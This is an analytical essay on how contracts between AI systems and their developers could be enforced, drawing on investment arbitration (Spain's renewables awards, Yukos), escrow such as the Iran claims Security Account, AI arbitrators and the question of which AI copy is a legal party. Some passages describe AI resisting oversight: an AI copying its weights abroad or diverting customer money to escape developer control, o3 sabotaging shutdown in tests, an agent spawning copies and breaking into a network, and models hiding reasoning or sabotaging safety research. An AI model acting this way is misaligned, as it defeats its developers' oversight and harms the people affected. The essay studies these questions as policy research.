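Nothing in the report of the case suggests that the judge disliked Blasket. A fair-minded judge in Brussels would probably have reached the same result, because EU law required it. An AI party would therefore have to consider both the attitudes of individual judges and whether the judges' governments had agreed on a rule that left them no choice.

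Outside the EU, the investors have done much better. In March 2026, the UK Supreme Court dismissed appeals by Spain and Zimbabwe and held that governments cannot use their immunity from lawsuits to stop an English court from registering an ICSID award. The law firm Ashurst notes that this brings the UK into line with the United States and Australia. Infobae's *EEUU rechaza el recurso de España y despeja el camino* (2026), which relies largely on information from the creditors, reports that Australian courts have recognised awards worth more than €400 million and that Singapore's Supreme Court has also ruled for the creditors.

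In June 2026, the US Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's case against enforcement. That month, Euronews' *EU Commission to defend Spain in €106m US energy lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Commission would support Spain in another American case. The Commission's opposition has not stopped American courts from enforcing the awards. Akin's *Creditors Prevail Again* (2026) describes how a federal court in Washington enforced four more in late September. Spain argued that obeying an American judgment would force it to break EU law. The court replied that enforcement required nothing Spain had not already accepted in the ICSID Convention, and that its own job was only to check that ICSID had jurisdiction, that the award was authentic and that ICSID would treat it as binding. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) counts 13 American judgments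 against Spain.

The United States was not perfectly neutral, since Blasket is American and the US government had urged the Supreme Court to reject Spain's petition. But courts in Britain, Australia and Singapore, which had less obvious reason to favour Blasket, also ruled against Spain.

These courts disagree on whether investors can transfer their awards. The court in Washington allowed Blasket to enforce awards that other investors had won, but on 2 November 2026 the English Court of Appeal held that the winners of a €29.3 million award could not transfer the right to enforce it (Dourou, 2026, *Spain Blocks Investors' €29M ICSID Award Assignment*). This could matter to an AI party, because its foundation might want to sell an award to a fund with the money and patience for years of litigation. The buyer could then sue in its own name in Washington but not in London.

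Creditors' wins in court have not yet led to payment. In June 2026, Spain still had not paid 27 awards against it, worth more than €2.3 billion, and Akin considers it an open question whether creditors can seize Spanish assets in the United States.

After the EU's 27 member states closed their courts to the investors, the investors could still go to courts elsewhere. An AI party suing in its own name has no such alternative, because no country's courts are open to it yet. A foundation is in a better position because ordinary courts will already hear it, so governments would have to take new action to shut it out. Shutting it out everywhere would require either a very broad agreement or governments independently deciding to do so at about the same time.

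The EU's reason for refusing also suggests when governments might do this. Its highest court objected to outsiders having the last word on EU law, and a government might similarly object to a foreign tribunal having the last word on when a developer may shut down its own AI system. Governments seem less likely to unite over a dispute about an unpaid invoice.

### Could an AI system be the judge?

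If the problem is that every judge is human, an obvious remedy is an AI judge. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration, already offers an AI Arbitrator. According to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), both parties must agree to use it, and it handles only low-value construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. It summarises each side's case, lets the parties comment on the summary, and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and signs. The association expects this to take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75.

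The human signature is meant to help make the award enforceable. The New York Convention refers to awards "made by arbitrators", and a court might decide that this excludes an award no human made, or that enforcing one would offend public policy. Akin thinks the signature reduces this risk but may not remove it. However, an AI party that distrusts human arbitrators gains little from a draft that a human arbitrator can rewrite.

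American law may allow parties to do without a human arbitrator's signature. *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) argues that people in arbitration may set their own standard of fairness, and that others should not forbid an informed choice of an AI arbitrator. If that is right, a foundation and a developer could agree to have an AI system decide their dispute alone. The award might be enforceable in the United States but not in some other countries.

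The parties would still have to choose the AI system, and the choice can affect who wins. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment by three people from Kleros, a company that resolves disputes using panels of randomly selected online jurors. They gave AI models 99 real disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers, with the same instructions the human jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. Switching to the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, changed the result in 11 cases, ten of them in the exchange's favour.

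One customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The exchange produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older Claude model treated this as a strong sign of fraud. The newer one agreed that the exchange's defence was weak, but found that the customer had not proved their case.

The experiment was small, used disputes from a single company, and Kleros has a commercial interest in human jurors. Nobody established the correct result in each case, so the experiment shows that models differ but not which of them is biased. Even so, a developer that signed thousands of contracts could test several models on old disputes and write the most favourable one into its standard terms. Naming a fixed version would prevent later updates from changing the odds, but it would also let anyone with access to that version rehearse arguments on it until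 one worked, and an AI party might be better at this than its developer.

The Kleros researchers suggest using a panel of several models, with rules that require disclosure of the models and let the parties challenge them. A panel helps when its members lean in different directions, but the three models in the experiment mostly leaned the same way. The published counts imply that a majority vote among them would have favoured the customer in at most seven of the 99 cases, half as many as Opus 4.7 did alone.

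When one party is an AI system, it also matters who made the judge. If the developer in the drug case trained the judge, it could retrain it before the hearing, and no sensible AI party would accept that. If a rival developer trained the judge, the rival might want its competitor to lose, but it would not want a ruling that its own AI systems could use against it. If the judge ran on the same weights (the stored numbers that define a trained model) as the claimant, the developer could reasonably object that the judge might share the claimant's goals. Disclosure rules would reveal a shared developer or shared weights, but they would be less useful against similarities that come from training on much of the same public text.

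One compromise would be a mixed panel, with a model named by the AI party, a human named by the developer, and a president whom both accept. The AI party would then choose one member, as a foreign investor does. But the president would often have the deciding vote, and if the two sides couldn't agree on one, an outside body, for now one run by humans, would have to choose.

Another idea, from the online discussion of Nardo's proposal, is to let a future AI system settle any disputes, in the hope that it will be more capable and will share human values. Neither side can pick a favourable judge if neither knows what the judge will be like. But the developer is one of the few organisations that might build the future system, and the AI party could be retired long before the new one exists.

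Whichever AI system decided the case, human judges would still have to enforce the award. The more of the award they could review, the more their partiality would matter. In the Spanish cases, the court in Washington could check only a short list of things, and an AI party would want any new treaty to keep the list that short.

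## What can an AI system collect when the other side controls everything it owns?

Even if the tribunal rules for the AI system in the drug case and a court agrees to enforce the award, someone must still find $1 million of the developer's money within that court's reach. Someone must also be left to claim it if the developer has since stopped running the system. Foreign investors can usually do both because some of their assets were never in the host state.

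### How the owners of Yukos outlived it

Yukos was once Russia's largest private oil producer. OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, describes how the Kremlin bankrupted the company between 2003 and 2006 with multi-billion-dollar fines for alleged unpaid taxes. The state oil company Rosneft later acquired Yukos's main production unit at a discount of more than 60%. Because Yukos was bankrupt and its oilfields belonged to its opponent, it was in no position to sue.

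But its shareholders could still sue. Three companies that had held most of the shares brought claims against Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, and in 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded them just over $50 billion. Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* describes this as the largest sum in the history of investment treaty arbitration. The tribunal also awarded about $50 million for legal costs, which gives some idea of how expensive such a case is. Russia had the oilfields, but it could not close the shareholder companies or stop them from paying their lawyers.

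The shareholders could also try to collect from property that Russia owns in other countries, but this has gone badly. Russia fought the awards in the Dutch courts until October 2025, when the Dutch Supreme Court rejected its last appeal and declared "a definitive end" to the dispute (AP, 2025). The English courts had paused their own case for eight years to wait for the Dutch one, according to WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026). In March 2026 the High Court in London let the shareholders pursue Russian assets in Britain. The judge held that bribery by Yukos's earlier owners would be no defence even if Russia could prove it, and Russia succeeded only on legal costs.

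By then the shareholders had recovered about $1.9 million, mostly by selling vodka trademarks, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026). The Insider's *Суд в Лондоне разрешил бывшим акционерам ЮКОСа взыскивать российские активы в Великобритании* counts 18 brands, including Stolichnaya. With interest, Russia now owes the shareholders more than $66 billion, so they have collected about three cents per $1,000.

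*DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit* (Dreid, 2026) reported in November that a federal court in Washington had put the creditors' American case on hold. At the end of that month, Russia told a London court that creditors could not seize its land in Kensington because British sanctions had stopped it from developing the site commercially (Beaver, 2026, *Russia's London Land Targeted In $66B Yukos Award Fight*). The argument relies on the rule that creditors can usually seize a government's commercial property but not property it uses for public purposes.

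A developer would be easier to collect from than Russia, which is an unusually stubborn debtor. Companies have no sovereign immunity, so a court can seize a developer's bank balance, its buildings and the payments its customers owe it. A claimant with a valid award against a solvent developer could probably collect $1 million without much trouble if a court were willing to enforce the award, but an AI system may never become such a claimant.

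### What is left when the developer switches the system off?

An AI system today has no equivalent of Yukos's shareholders. It runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, and the developer holds its weights, the records of what it agreed to, and any account in its name. Its owner is the company it would be suing. If the developer retires the model, no independent party has both a reason and a right to bring a claim.

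The system could try to build up assets outside the developer's control, perhaps by persuading a customer to send money to a foreign account or by copying its weights to a server abroad. Under present law it would be taking the developer's property, and developers employ security teams to prevent this. Even if it succeeded, the money would be in a bank that has to obey some government. A copy of the weights held abroad with the developer's consent would be safer, though it isn't obvious that the copy would inherit the claim. A tribunal could also order the developer to keep the system running until the case ended, but the developer would still be able to shut it down.

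A foundation of the kind described earlier would fill part of this gap, because it exists separately from the developer and retiring the model does not dissolve it. But it starts without money. The Yukos shareholders could spend tens of millions of dollars on their case because they were pursuing $50 billion. A foundation whose only asset was a disputed claim for $1 million might not be able to hire a law firm, and the developer would know this. So a developer would probably make its promise more credible by paying the foundation a legal budget on signing than by adding the same amount to the price.

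### When is it cheaper not to pay?

Suppose the foundation does have a legal budget. Refusing to pay costs the developer $200,000 in legal fees and lost goodwill, whatever the result. The foundation wins an award nine times out of ten and collects on three in ten of the awards it wins. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

The foundation has a 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, probability of collecting. Refusing to pay therefore costs the developer $200,000 plus 0.27 × $1 million, or $470,000 on average, while paying costs $1 million. The developer saves an average of $530,000 by breaking its promise, and it saves more if the foundation can't sue.

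Suppose the developer puts some of the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the tribunal orders its release. The foundation still has to win, but it no longer has to collect that part of the money from the developer. If half the money is in escrow, refusing costs the developer $200,000 in fees, an average of $450,000 from the escrow account and an average of $135,000 from the rest.

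| Share of the $1 million in escrow | Average cost of refusing | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $470,000 | Refuse |
| Half | $785,000 | Refuse |
| 84% | About $1,000,000 | No difference |
| All | $1,100,000 | Pay |

In this example, putting half the money in escrow does not make the developer's promise credible. It raises what the system can expect to collect if the developer refuses to pay from $270,000 to $585,000, but the developer still does better by refusing. The promise becomes credible only when the escrow account holds nearly all the money.

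The last row does not depend on the three-in-ten chance of collecting, because a developer that has deposited the whole sum gains nothing from hiding its assets or from hostile courts abroad. It still depends on the tribunal. If arguing the case cost the developer nothing, refusing would cost $900,000 on average, less than the $1 million it owes, so it would be worth arguing every time in the hope that the tribunal made a mistake. One fix is to have the developer deposit $1.2 million, with the extra $200,000 going back to it if it pays on time and to an unconnected charity if it loses. The foundation should not get the extra money, since that would give it a reason to invent disputes.

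Offering a higher price instead makes the promise more tempting to break, as noted earlier. In the example, if the promise is doubled to $2 million without escrow, the developer's saving from refusing to pay rises to $1.26 million. A very high offer may also be hard to believe, according to Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which discusses deals with misaligned models too weak to seize power themselves.

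### The account that paid claims against Iran

Governments have used escrow on a large scale for claims of this kind. After the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran began in November 1979, the United States froze Iranian assets. Algeria brokered a settlement that both governments accepted on 19 January 1981. The settlement set up the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which has nine members. Each government chooses three, and the other three come from other countries.

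The settlement also created a Security Account to pay awards against Iran. According to the background section of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the United States released about $2 billion of frozen Iranian money in August 1981, on top of roughly $8 billion in January. Of the $2 billion, $1 billion went into the Security Account and the rest went to Iran. A Dutch bank held the account, and Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent. An American company that won an award could therefore be paid from the account without having to find Iranian property.

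Whenever the account's balance fell below $500 million, Iran also had to "promptly make new deposits" to restore that minimum. The duty would last until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award, and Iran would then get back whatever was left. Interest went into a separate account, and the tribunal allowed Iran to refill the main one from it.

The account served its main purpose. Americans filed about 4,700 private claims, and the U.S. Department of State put the resulting awards at more than $2.5 billion. That is more than two and a half times the original deposit, so interest and new money must have covered much of it. The balance often fell below $500 million after big payments, and for many years Iran refilled it.

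On 5 November 1992 the account's balance dropped to about $253.6 million. The Dutch bank notified Iran the same day, but Iran, which had replenished the account before, did not restore the minimum this time. The United States filed a complaint in 1993 with the tribunal, which held a hearing in 1999 and decided the case in December 2000.

Iran argued that the account existed only to pay awards. By its count, two private claims were still pending, worth at most $62 million before interest, and the account could easily cover them. It also pointed out that no other state had ever had to give such a guarantee, and that the United States had given none in return. The United States replied that the text set a minimum of $500 million, whatever the size of the claims. It had given up its hold on Iran's assets in exchange for this account, and the fixed minimum avoided the need to estimate what pending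 claims were worth. The tribunal agreed with the United States that Iran was breaking its obligation, but issued no order because it expected Iran to comply.

Iran did not comply, and the United States returned to the tribunal. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal requested that Iran refill the account but acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its decisions. It also refused to make Iran's own claims wait until Iran complied. Iran maintained that it had broken the terms of the agreement but still served its purpose, because it had paid every award. Its representative repeated a promise to add money if an award ever required it.

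Iran has a point. Few claims remained when it failed to refill the account, and no American claimant appears to have gone unpaid because of it. But refilling the account depended on Iran's goodwill. Money already in the Dutch bank paid claimants whether or not Iran still liked the deal, while the duty to add more was another promise that someone would have had to enforce. In the drug case, a developer that deposits the full $1 million at the start makes no further promise of this kind. If it instead deposits $200,000 and promises to top it up, that promise is almost as doubtful as the original one.

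The same dispute involved two other accounts. One was a fixed fund of $50 million for small American claims, which no one had a duty to refill. It grew to about $57.8 million through investment, but awards and interest came to more than $86 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014) records that claimants received only about 35% of the interest due to them. The United States government controlled the other, a trust account holding Iran's money for buying American weapons. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) discusses the settlement under which Iran got the money back, with $1.3 billion in interest, some 37 years after the crisis. The two governments had many tangled claims over those weapons, so control of the account was probably not the only reason for the delay. But an AI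 system whose savings were an entry in its developer's books would be in Iran's position, without a government to negotiate for it.

### Who would hold the account?

The United States could insist on the Security Account because it already held about $10 billion of Iran's money. An AI system's only comparable leverage over its developer is work it hasn't yet delivered. The developer therefore has to fund the account before the system hands over the drug design.

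A bank in a third country is the obvious holder of the deposit. Under an agreement with the developer and the foundation, the bank would pay the foundation if the tribunal ruled in its favor and otherwise return the money to the developer. The bank's nationality matters as well as its location. The United States controlled some Iranian assets in overseas branches of American banks, so an American developer's deposit in the London branch of an American bank would give little protection against the American government.

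The bank would not always obey the tribunal either. Under the 1981 arrangement, neither the Dutch bank nor Algeria's central bank had to follow tribunal decisions that harmed its own rights under the agreement. A commercial bank would surely ask for similar protection, and if both sides sued it, it may freeze the account until a court tells it what to do.

Several other parties might try to take the money:

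- The developer's creditors, if it went bankrupt and the agreement left the deposit as its property. Good drafting can mostly prevent this.
- The government of the bank's country, through sanctions or a law against paying AI systems. Splitting the deposit among banks in several countries would limit the loss.
- The foundation's own trustees, once the bank had paid them.
- People with claims against the AI system, which would be a reasonable use of the money if the claims were good.

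The main achievement of full escrow is that it keeps the developer off the list. It also removes one reason for retiring the model, since switching off the claimant no longer cancels the debt. The developer may have many other reasons, and a deposit of money does not necessarily give the system what it wanted. The foundation could rent computers from another company, but it could not run the system on them without the weights. This hardly matters for a system that cares about something outside itself, such as animal welfare, because the foundation can spend the money on that cause whether or not the system is running.

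Checking that the account exists would be as hard for the system as checking Nardo's contracts. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers cryptographic proof but knows of no scheme that would let a language model check a secret key by its own internal computation. The model would have to use an outside tool, which the developer could tamper with. He instead suggests an honesty tag of the kind described earlier, a fixed phrase that the company would filter out of messages from anyone else. The system would still have to trust the company's rule about using the tag.

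### Paying in stages

Full escrow ties up a lot of money, and a developer with thousands of contracts might refuse it. Splitting a deal into smaller trades reduces the amount at risk. Salib and Goldstein's argument for contracts already relies on small, repeated exchanges.

Suppose the system designs eight drugs instead of one. Each is worth $300,000 to the developer, which pays for each with $125,000 of computing time on delivery. After the seventh drug arrives, the developer can save $125,000 by not paying. But the system would then withhold the eighth drug, and the developer would lose the $175,000 it expected to gain on that one, so the developer does better to pay.

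The developer will not pay for the eighth drug, because there is no ninth to lose. The system can foresee this, so it doesn't deliver the eighth. The seventh drug is now the last, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to the sixth, until no drugs are traded. Putting the final $125,000 in escrow prevents this. On the earlier assumptions, refusing the last payment would then cost the developer $312,500 on average, so the eighth trade goes ahead, and so do the seven before it. A $125,000 escrow therefore secures all eight trades as well as a $1 million escrow would.

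In practice, people rarely reason back from the last trade, and a deal can survive without escrow if neither side knows which trade is the last. But the developer decides when to retire the model, so it can know that a trade is the last while the system still expects more. That is a good reason to always keep at least one payment in escrow.

Staging also works badly for goods that cannot be divided. Seven eighths of a molecule's structure may be worth nothing, so once the developer had paid seven of the eight instalments, the system could demand a higher price for the last piece.

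### Deals that finish quickly, and compensation that comes later

A promise is easiest to trust when the other side keeps it almost immediately. Redwood Research recommends immediate payment where a model can show at once that it has helped, partly because this builds a record of humans keeping their word. If a model tells its developer about a security hole in the data centre, engineers can check within a day whether the hole is real, and that same evening the foundation can make a donation the model chose. If a model demonstrates that it can hide its reasoning, researchers can also examine the demonstration straight away.

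Other kinds of help take years to confirm. A developer can't easily tell whether a model has stopped sabotaging safety research or will refrain from trying to take over the company. Redwood's researchers therefore expect most of the payment to be held in escrow and invested until society is stable and better tools can show what the model did. They think this suits models that don't mind waiting. It also gives a model a stake in humans remaining in control, since otherwise nobody would pay it. But the AI system has to believe that the holder will survive and stay honest for a period nobody can specify. The Security Account still existed 23 years after the two governments agreed to it, which is mildly encouraging, though those governments could complain if the holder misbehaved.

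Finnveden, writing for Redwood Research, also proposes a promise that needs no contract. A company would announce that if it later learns that an AI system did something it reasonably believed would help humans at the system's own expense, the company will try to share enough of the benefit that the system does not regret it. The payment would depend on how much the system lost and how much humans gained. The company would save the system's weights, and ideally its instructions and conversations, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened. Finnveden is optimistic about these investigations because he expects far more capable AI systems to eventually carry them out if things go well.

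He also suggests a narrower version that covers only systems deceived by humans, much like the compensation for safety tests mentioned earlier. The broad version covers cases that no contract could foresee, and storing the data costs little compared with training a model. But it is very weak as a legal promise, because it sets no amount or deadline and the company that owes the money also judges whether it owes any. A company could strengthen it cheaply by depositing copies of the records with the foundation and paying a fixed share of its revenue into an escrow account each year for compensation. The foundation could then at least show a tribunal what had happened, and there would be some money to award.

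### When the AI system owes the money

Humans may also be unable to collect from an AI system. Suppose the developer in the drug case provides the $1 million of computing time first, and the system uses it for its own purposes and delivers a design that it knows is worthless. The developer wins in arbitration, but the system has used up the computing time and has no bank account or house. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof because it has too few reachable assets for a judgment to hurt it.

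A judgment-proof party also has less reason to be careful. Suppose an AI system designs a water-treatment process for a town, and a mistake would cause $10 million of damage. For $50,000, the system could run extra tests that cut the chance of a mistake from 2% to 1%. The tests save the town $100,000 on average, so they are worth doing. If the system owns $10 million, testing saves it $100,000 in expected damages, so it runs the tests. If it owns $1 million, that is the most it can lose, so testing saves it only $10,000 and it skips the tests. The tests are worth their cost to the system only if it has at least $5 million to lose.

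Non-financial penalties may not deter an AI system. Salib and Goldstein argue that a system that already expects humans to turn it off has little more to fear from legal penalties. They see this as an argument for letting AI systems own property, since a system with savings has something to lose. Humans who worry that AI systems will cheat them therefore have a self-interested reason to let those systems build up some wealth.

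A deposit is the simplest remedy. The AI party puts money in escrow before it starts work and loses the money if the tribunal rules against it. Courts already ask for something similar from parties they don't expect to pay. In October 2026 England's Court of Appeal ordered Russia to provide nearly £1 million in security before its appeal in the Yukos case, citing a "real risk" that it would refuse to pay if it lost (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). A new AI party has no money to deposit, but its customers can hold back part of its pay until the work has proved sound. In the drug case the payment could stay in escrow until the drug passed its first trials, so the same $1 million would protect both sides.

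Held-back pay works when the possible damage is about as large as the contract price. It would not cover the town, whose water system could suffer damage far greater than any fee, so the AI party would need insurance. An insurer that expected a 2% chance of paying $10 million would charge at least $200,000, and half as much if it could confirm that the system had run the extra tests. The discount gives the system a reason to test even though it owns almost nothing. If the insurer can't check, it charges everyone the same, so the town still gets its money but the system has no reason to be careful.

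Insurers also depend on accidents happening separately. If a thousand towns hire a thousand human engineers, a few designs fail each year and the premiums cover them. If one AI model does all thousand designs, a single flaw could make them all fail, and the insurer would owe $10 billion at once. Most insurers would therefore limit their total payout for any one model's failures, leaving the towns to bear the largest losses.

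A legislature could fill that gap by making the developer guarantee its system's debts. Humans could then sue a party with money that a court can seize, and the developer can probably inspect the system better than any insurer could. But a company that has to pay for its system's broken promises will want to decide which promises the system makes, so the guarantee would return to the developer much of the control that the foundation and the escrow account were supposed to take away.

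## Which copy is the claimant, and whom does the award bind?

Whether the AI system in the drug case is owed money or owes it, the tribunal has to know which system it is dealing with. The example has assumed there is only one, but suppose the developer was running 1,000 copies, or instances, of the model. One instance agreed to the deal in January and stopped running an hour later. Several hundred others worked on the chemistry, and one of them wrote up the design. In the autumn the developer fine-tuned the model, moved its customers to the new version, and kept the original weights on a disk. If the tribunal now awards $1 million, it isn't obvious who should get it.

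### One debt, one party

An award settles a dispute only if the party that made the contract still exists to collect, can collect only once, and must accept the result if it loses. A mining company meets these conditions automatically. Its directors and shareholders may all change between the contract and the award, but the claim stays with the registered company. If the company loses, its sales department can't bring the same claim again.

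The instance that agreed to the drug deal can't collect, because it has stopped running. The successor could, but its goals may differ. If the original's goal was for the money to go to animal welfare and the extra training removed that goal, paying the successor does nothing for the system that did the work.

The developer worries more about paying twice for the same work. Each of the 1,000 instances can truthfully tell the tribunal that a copy of it designed the drug. If each recovered $1 million, the developer would owe $1 billion for one molecule, and a developer that expected this would never sign. The tribunal could instead divide the $1 million equally, giving each instance $1,000. But the developer controls the number of instances, and if it started another 9,000 before the hearing, each share would fall to $100.

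Copying also makes it hard to hold a loser to the result. Suppose an instance has a weak claim that a tribunal would uphold one time in 20. If its defeat doesn't bind the other copies, 20 of them can each bring the claim to a new tribunal. The developer would have to win all 20 cases, and the chance that it loses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 attempts it is over 99%. These figures assume that tribunals decide independently, which real ones would not fully do, but later copies could also read the earlier awards and drop the arguments that had failed.

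### Investors who claimed twice, and 60,000 who claimed together

Investment tribunals have struggled with a much milder version of this problem. In September 2001, two tribunals ruled ten days apart on the same dispute over a Czech television station. Ronald Lauder, an American businessman, had brought a claim under the Czech Republic's treaty with the United States. CME, a Dutch company he controlled, had brought one under the Czech Republic's treaty with the Netherlands. Lauder's tribunal awarded him nothing. CME's tribunal found that the Czech Republic had broken the Dutch treaty, and CME eventually won about $270 million plus interest.

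Lauder's defeat did not bind CME because they were different parties relying on different treaties. The Czech government was partly to blame, since it had declined to combine the cases. But the problem arose with only two claimants, and everybody knew they were connected.

In *Abaclat v. Argentina*, the difficulty was the number of claimants. After Argentina defaulted on its bonds in 2001, about 60,000 Italian bondholders joined in one ICSID case. The ICSID Convention does not mention mass claims, but in 2011 the tribunal agreed, over one arbitrator's dissent, to hear the bondholders' claims together. The parties later settled.

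Mass claims could be useful to AI parties. Suppose a developer had promised each of 1,000 instances $1,000 of computing time for a separate task. If an arbitration costs $50,000, no instance would claim alone, and the developer could break every promise without facing a claim. Together the instances have a $1 million claim that is worth bringing. But AI instances could be copied during the hearing, whereas the tribunal in *Abaclat* had a fixed group of Italian claimants whom it could check against bank records.

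### Where does one AI system end?

A tribunal needs a rule about what counts as one AI party before it can join claims or reject duplicates. There are four obvious candidates.

| Who counts as the party | In the drug case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | The copy that agreed in January | It stopped running within the hour, so it can neither collect nor pay |
| The weights | Every copy that runs on the original numbers | Copies with different instructions may want different things, and the successor has different weights |
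| The model family | The original, its successor and later versions | The developer decides what joins the family, and could train a later member to drop the claim |
| A registered company | The company that signed, whichever models run it | Somebody owns the company and may empty it |

Salib told Filan that there may be no natural unit of legal personhood to discover. He would choose the unit that is easiest to keep track of and causes the fewest conflicts among its members. Property once belonged to households, which in practice meant fathers, and that system worked, although individual ownership is better. The law also holds people to debts that their younger selves took on, however much they have changed since. On this approach, it makes sense to treat copies as one party if they want similar things and can communicate, but not to combine members of two feuding clans into one legal person.

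Identical copies of a model may want different things. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that some goals are about whoever has them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, a model that wants animals to be helped won't care which copy spends $1 million on helping them, but a model that wants to do the helping itself will compete with its copies for the money. Copies can also be given different instructions. If one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, they may cooperate or fight over the budget.

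There is a little evidence about how real models behave. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. That's possible, but small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons, and resisting shutdown in a test is very different from sharing money.

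Having the same weights may not be enough to make two instances one agent. *different senses in which two ais can be the same* discusses debates in which one model plays both debaters and the judge. The judge's role came with very different incentives in training, which is a reason to count it separately and slightly weakens the objection to a judge built on the claimant's weights. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, find that much of the literature presupposes some answer to the question of identity but has no framework for counting models. They propose a four-level framework.

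An award can be useless if the tribunal misjudges which copies count as a single party. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything Betty does and hand Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two parties in the first case and as one in the second. An AI system that lost an arbitration could similarly let one copy take the loss while another kept the money.

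Naming the party is harder still when many agents act at once. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) points out that agents working together may come from different AI companies, and that some exist for only a few seconds.

### A company that AI systems run

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. One part, *thin identity*, connects an AI system's acts to a human who may have to answer for them. In their invented example, a homeowner asks an AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and calls in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the models involved no longer exist. With thin identity, the FBI would know which human was behind the model that broke in.

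*Thick identity* picks out a lasting AI agent with stable goals. The law needs this concept when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, a court may hold the shop liable, but the law must also be able to punish the assistant. Similarly, Arbel and colleagues want penalties that fall on the AI agent and interfere with its plans.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it stays the same legal person when the models that run it change. Humans own it and, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, would have to disclose who they are and publicly record any sale. AI systems manage it. The owner gives one of them a secret digital key, and the law treats anything done with that key as the company's act. The manager can give other instances limited permissions, such as spending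 up to $100. Banks and customers check each permission against a public registry, so they don't need to know how many AI systems there are or whether today's instance is the same as yesterday's.

This provides thin identity almost by definition, since every act can be traced to a company and every company to an owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop without anyone designing it. The company holds the money and computing time that its AI managers need. If a manager gives full control to a system with other goals, that system will spend the money on those goals, and the law won't help the manager recover it. Managers therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Those that choose badly will run their companies out of money, and the surviving companies will tend to have consistent goals.

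This prediction is based on how human firms behave, and it may be right. But human firms can survive for a long time with managers who steal from them. Arbel and colleagues also concede that AI systems may be no better than humans at detecting one another's goals. An award relies mainly on thin identity and a registration number, neither of which depends on the prediction.

### Would an A-corp fix the drug case?

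If an A-corp signed the drug contract, only that company can claim under it. The tribunal can quickly turn away an instance that has the same weights and sincerely believes it designed the molecule but doesn't have the company's key. If the manager copies itself along with the key, there is still legally one company with one claim. But one copy might settle for $300,000 while another was preparing for the hearing, and the settlement would bind the company.

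An AI system could still run several companies. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding them to discourage this, and they note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. That is reasonable for everyday business, but if a company costs $500 to register, a second chance at winning $1 million is cheap. This hardly matters under an ordinary contract, since the second company signed nothing. But a treaty can protect every investor that lost something, as the American and Dutch treaties did for Lauder and CME. Public ownership records would show that two A-corps were connected, but Lauder and CME were openly connected and both still brought claims. A treaty for AI parties would need a rule that a claim by one company bars claims by any others with the same owner or the same managers.

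An A-corp also gives the winner a party to enforce the award against. If the design was worthless and the developer wins, the company owes the money and cannot avoid this by blaming one rogue instance. Its owners would normally lose no more than their stake, though a court could make them pay more if they had kept the company short of money or used it for fraud.

The company may have nothing left to pay with, though, so the developer would still want a deposit or insurance. Arbel and colleagues hope the managers will be careful because they need the company's assets later. This should work for a system with long-term plans, such as one that wants to keep searching for prime numbers. But a system that wants $1 million spent on animal welfare can have the company donate the money the day it arrives, leaving nothing to pay a penalty with.

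### Whose company is it?

Human ownership is the biggest difficulty for an AI system that wants an independent claimant. Arbel and colleagues want a human owner so that someone answers for what AI systems do. In the drug case the natural owner is the developer, which could pay the $1 million award to the company and take it back the next day as a dividend.

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner whose AI systems have different goals might take all the assets and close the company. They reply that the owner of a successful company may prefer to let the systems spend some of its money freely, as a kind of salary. This protection depends on how long the owner expects to need the systems. Suppose willing AI managers earn the owner $300,000 a year more than resentful ones. Over five years that is worth $1.5 million, so the owner does better to leave the $1 million alone, but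 over two years it is worth only $600,000, so the owner does better to take the money. The salary therefore protects a system least when its developer is about to retire it, as in the drug case.

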